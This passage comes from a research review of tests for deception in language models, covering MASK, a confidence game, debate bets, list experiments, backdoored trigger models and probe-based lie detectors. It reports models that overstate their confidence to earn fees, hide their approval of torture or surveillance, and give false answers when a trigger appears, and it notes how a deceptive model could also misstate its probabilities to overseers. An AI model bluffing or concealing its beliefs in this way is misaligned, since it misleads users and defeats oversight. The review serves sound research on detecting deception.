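Weak beliefs can also make a model appear to lie when pressure has no effect on it. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) used 300 MASK cases, asked for three answers with pressure and three without, and took the majority of each set. The paper notes that some of these cases involve facts about which the model's belief is weak. Suppose a model gives one of two possible answers 60% of the time, whether or not it is under pressure. The majority of three will be that answer 64.8% of the time,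 so the two majorities will differ, and the model will be scored as lying, in 2 × 0.648 × 0.352 = 46% of such cases. Comparing two sets of answers given without pressure would show how many apparent lies to expect from noise alone.

Later results on MASK vary widely. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives an honesty score of 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and about 45% for the Code World Model itself. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises a similar experiment in which about 83% yielded to pressure. Some of the variation may come from evasion, because Ren and colleagues don't count an evasive reply as a lie, so a model that dodged every question would get a perfect honesty score.

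The scores also don't show how good a model is at deceiving. *Lies We Can See* (2026) had 12 models play the impostor in a social game and found no significant relationship between their success in the game and their MASK honesty scores. Twelve models are too few to rule out a modest relationship, though it wouldn't be surprising if there were none, because willingness to lie is different from skill at lying.

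Smith and colleagues doubt that models take MASK's situations seriously. They asked several Google models whether they would expect to see MASK's prompts in real use. The larger and newer models generally found most of the prompts unconvincing, and all but the Gemma model rated most groups of MASK prompts as much less plausible than prompts from real users. When the researchers told Gemini that it could stop role-playing, it almost always did. Asking about plausibility may itself have led the models to rate the prompts as less plausible, but Gemini was already adding stage directions to its answers before it was asked.

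### Changing the payoff and the audience

In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) gave a model a reason to misreport its confidence and varied the strength of that reason. In their game, a user can do a task herself or pay the model a fee to attempt it. The model knows whether its chance of success is high or low, and tells the user that its confidence is high or low. It earns the fee even if it fails. After the first of two rounds, the user revises her opinion of the model's honesty and ability. In the experiment, a program that follows Bayes' rule plays the user.

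If the model cared only about fees, it would provably not stay honest in this game. A user who expected honesty would attribute any failure to bad luck, so the model could claim high confidence on a hard task without damaging its reputation.

The language model claimed high confidence on 56.0% of the tasks it would probably fail, but low confidence on only 1.7% of those it would probably complete. Because the prompt gave the true chance of success, there is little doubt about what the model believed, which is an advantage over most of the tests described so far. The model also seems to have made the false claims because of the payoffs it expected. Arghal and colleagues asked it how much it expected to earn from each report, and when the two amounts differed, it chose the report with the higher expected payoff 95.2% of the time.

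The model bluffed more when the current fee mattered more than the next one. In theory, if a single failure would end the user's trust, bluffing should jump once the current fee becomes important enough. The model's bluffing rate rose by 12 percentage points in that case. But it also rose by 16 points when the model's reputation was safe, where a well-informed player would bluff on every hard task no matter how important the current fee was. The model predicted that the user would accept a claim of high confidence only 68% of the time, when she always would.

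Arghal and colleagues tested 100 combinations of the user's opinion and the weight on the current fee. In 36 of them, no report could affect the model's earnings. The model bluffed on at least half of the hard tasks in 75 combinations, which must include at least 11 of those 36. It may not have realised that bluffing was pointless there, given how badly it predicted the user. It may also have treated bluffing as the point of the game, or it may overstate its confidence out of habit.

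Paying the model when the user does the task herself would help to show whether it overstates its confidence for money or by habit. A model that bluffs for money should start claiming low confidence on easy tasks, while one that overstates by habit should keep doing so. Arghal and colleagues describe no such condition among their main experiments.

One test compared the model's reports inside and outside the game on real multiple-choice maths questions. The model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 9.6 percentage points outside the game and by 19.2 points inside it. The reports were also less informative inside the game. Average confidence was 28.5 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones outside the game, but only 13.9 points higher inside it. A constant exaggeration would have left that difference unchanged, so a user could not correct the reports by subtracting a fixed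 amount from each one.

In Prasad and Nguyen's *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), ten models debated copies of themselves and bet between 0 and 100 on their chance of winning. The bets were private in one version and visible to both debaters in another. The opening bets averaged 64.1 in private and 63.5 in public, a difference well within what chance would produce. The models were overconfident, since a debater has a 50% chance against an equal opponent, but making the bets public didn't make them more overconfident.

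Prasad and Nguyen nevertheless suggest that the models adjusted their public bets strategically. When a model's private notes contained a number, its bet conflicted with the notes 20.4% of the time in the public version and 17.6% in the private one. That difference is small, and only 40% to 50% of the notes contained a number. It is also unclear whether a strategic model should raise or lower its public bet, because a high bet might intimidate the other debater or spur it on.

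An experiment in *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) comes closer to reversing the incentive. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B solved the same kinds of maths problem under two prompts, one promising praise for admitting doubt and the other for confident, concise answers. In 24 runs per condition, it hedged in three or four answers (12.5% to 16.7%) under the first prompt and one (4.2%) under the second. Promising praise for hedging is close to asking for it, and the experiment did not control for the model simply doing as asked.

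### What models admit about their own false answers

A model may contradict its own claim when asked how likely the claim is to be true. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, asked models for this probability and for how firmly they could defend the answer if challenged. Their test questions included 300 scenarios with conflicting motives and 334 cases from MASK. Another model read the reasoning and answers and flagged the deceptive ones. Even when the instructions didn't ask for anything false, it flagged between 8% and 57% of answers, depending on the model tested and the question set.

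Under neutral instructions, two of the models, Qwen3-32B and GLM-4.7-Flash, rated flagged answers 22 to 49 percentage points less likely to be right than other answers. They rated their ability to defend flagged answers only 2 to 18 points lower. Asad and colleagues also showed each model its answers in a new conversation, without the original instructions. The models still gave flagged answers a lower chance of being true, 16% to 56%, compared with 77% to 81% for the others.

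Asking for a probability can therefore expose many false answers. In a random pair of one flagged and one unflagged Qwen answer from the same set of questions, the flagged answer has the lower stated probability about 86% to 88% of the time. But this works because the model reports its doubts honestly immediately after giving a misleading answer. A model with the goal of keeping the truth from its overseers would have the same reason to misstate the probability as to give the false answer.

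Asad and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions wrongly whenever the prompt contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a female name. Two of these models gave their false answers average probabilities of 84% and 87%, so their answers and probabilities agreed. The training may have changed what the models believe when the trigger is present, or it may have taught them to state high confidence along with the wrong answer. Bets on the same questions could help to distinguish these explanations. If the models also bet on the false answers, they would believe those answers, in the working sense of belief, when the trigger was present.

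### Counting agreed statements

Researchers can also try to remove the reason to hide an answer. In a list experiment, people say how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. Half of them see a list with an extra, sensitive statement. If the average count is 2.0 without the extra statement and 2.3 with it, about 30% of people agree with that statement, though nobody has had to admit agreeing.

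*Hidden Topics* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5. The basic list had two true statements (the Earth revolves around the Sun, and dolphins are mammals) and two false ones (two plus two equals five, and the Earth is flat). The extra statement was that torture, mass surveillance, discrimination or a first nuclear strike "can sometimes be justified". Chupilkin gave each model each version of the list 100 times, in random order.

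Adding the statement about mass surveillance raised the count for all three models. Adding one about torture, discrimination or a nuclear strike raised it for Claude and Gemini but not for GPT-5. When Chupilkin asked direct yes-or-no questions, Claude approved of none of these, and the other two approved only of surveillance. He concludes that Claude and Gemini hide some approval under direct questioning but reveal it in the lists. As a check, he added "The Sun rises in the West" instead of a sensitive statement, and the counts didn't change.

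The check shows that the models don't simply give higher numbers for longer lists. But any model that knows where the Sun rises will leave out the statement about the sunrise, so the check doesn't show how models count debatable statements. A better comparison would be a debatable but harmless statement, such as "A comma splice can sometimes be justified", because a model has no reason to hide its opinion about commas. If a model counted that statement in a list but rejected it when asked directly, the difference would have to come from the form of the question.

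There are good reasons to expect such a difference. "Torture can sometimes be justified" may look like another claim to mark as correct or incorrect when it is listed with statements about dolphins and the shape of the Earth, and "sometimes" makes it easy to accept. A direct question sounds more like a request for approval. The two formats may also turn partial agreement into different answers. A model that agrees only slightly could answer "no" every time it is asked directly, but still include the statement in 30 of 100 counts. When Chupilkin let the models answer on a scale from 0 to 100, more statements received some agreement, though only surveillance scored above 50, and only for Gemini and GPT-5.

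The list also does little to hide the model's answer on the sensitive statement. In surveys of people, opinions usually differ on the other statements, so a count of three doesn't show whether someone agrees with the sensitive one. Here everyone knows that two of the four basic statements are true. A model that answers "three" has in effect said that it agrees with the sensitive statement, and a model capable of strategic concealment should be able to work that out.

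A list containing only the sensitive statement would be a useful control. The model would still give a count, but it would no longer even appear able to hide its view, since answering "one" or "zero" would reveal it. If Claude counted the statement about torture just as often there, the original result would be due to the counting format rather than the chance to hide. Chupilkin warns against treating the results as a model's fundamental beliefs and describes them as tendencies that may affect what it does in some contexts.

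### Validating a test without known cases

Even a well-controlled test needs a known error rate. Experimenters can estimate its false-alarm rate by running it on models that have no incentive to misreport, with the probabilities stated in the prompt. To estimate how often it misses strategic misreporting, they need known cases of it, which researchers still lack. Smith and colleagues see problems with all the obvious ways of getting such cases.

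Deception is clearest when a model writes down a plan to deceive. In 2025, the most sophisticated deception by language models that Smith and colleagues knew of still relied on written reasoning. Such reasoning is useful evidence about motives, but researchers who label cases only by what models write will count every deception without a written plan as honest. A test could then score well by detecting signs of a written plan, yet fail on a model that had learned not to write one.

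Another approach is to train a model to deceive. A developer could teach it a made-up fact, train it to deny the fact, and see whether the test detects the deception. Smith and colleagues point out that ordinary fine-tuning shapes what a model does, so the model may learn to deny the fact by reflex without having a reason to. Training on invented documents only sometimes implants a belief. The developer would normally check whether it had by asking the model, but that no longer works once the model has learned to hide the answer.

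They see more promise in beliefs that affect behaviour in other ways. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained models to believe that the user was of a particular gender and not to reveal this belief, which still changed how the models behaved. A developer could apply the same idea to price lists by training a model on documents that give an invented machine a 40% chance of failure, training it to report 10% to buyers, and checking whether its bets still fit 40%. This would test whether a price list can recover a hidden number, though the false report might still be a reflex.

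Researchers could also look for deception that arises on its own when models work as agents, since an agent's actions can contradict its claims. But in real work, each contradiction has more possible innocent explanations. Smith and colleagues also think it quite possible that the models of 2025 never deceived strategically in natural settings.

Most existing tests therefore rely on models that are playing a part or following instructions, and a detector trained on them can learn to detect something other than lying. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models, half of them given in the role of someone who rejects basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They then tested eight probes from earlier research that are meant to detect falsehoods from a network's internal activity.

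On Llama 3.3 70B, most of the probes did well when the true answers came from an ordinary assistant and the false ones from a character, but they could have done so by recognising the character. When von Klinski and colleagues placed both kinds of answer after the same description of the character, one probe's score fell from 0.90 to 0.33 and another's from 0.86 to 0.44, both below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

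Obedience was a large part of the problem. In one test, the prompt asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", broke the instruction by using round brackets, and the false answer, "[11]", followed it. Seven of the eight earlier approaches had at least one probe that ranked the false answer above the true one more than half the time, apparently because their training examples didn't separate truthfulness from obedience. A new probe, trained partly on true answers that disobeyed instructions, scored 0.98 with the characters and made no errors on the bracket test.

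Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even when the answer fits the character the model is playing. This makes sense for protecting users, who see the same false statement either way. But validating a varied-incentive test on these characters would show only whether the test detects departures from the model's usual answers. The characters had nothing to gain from being wrong, so they can't show whether the test detects a motive.
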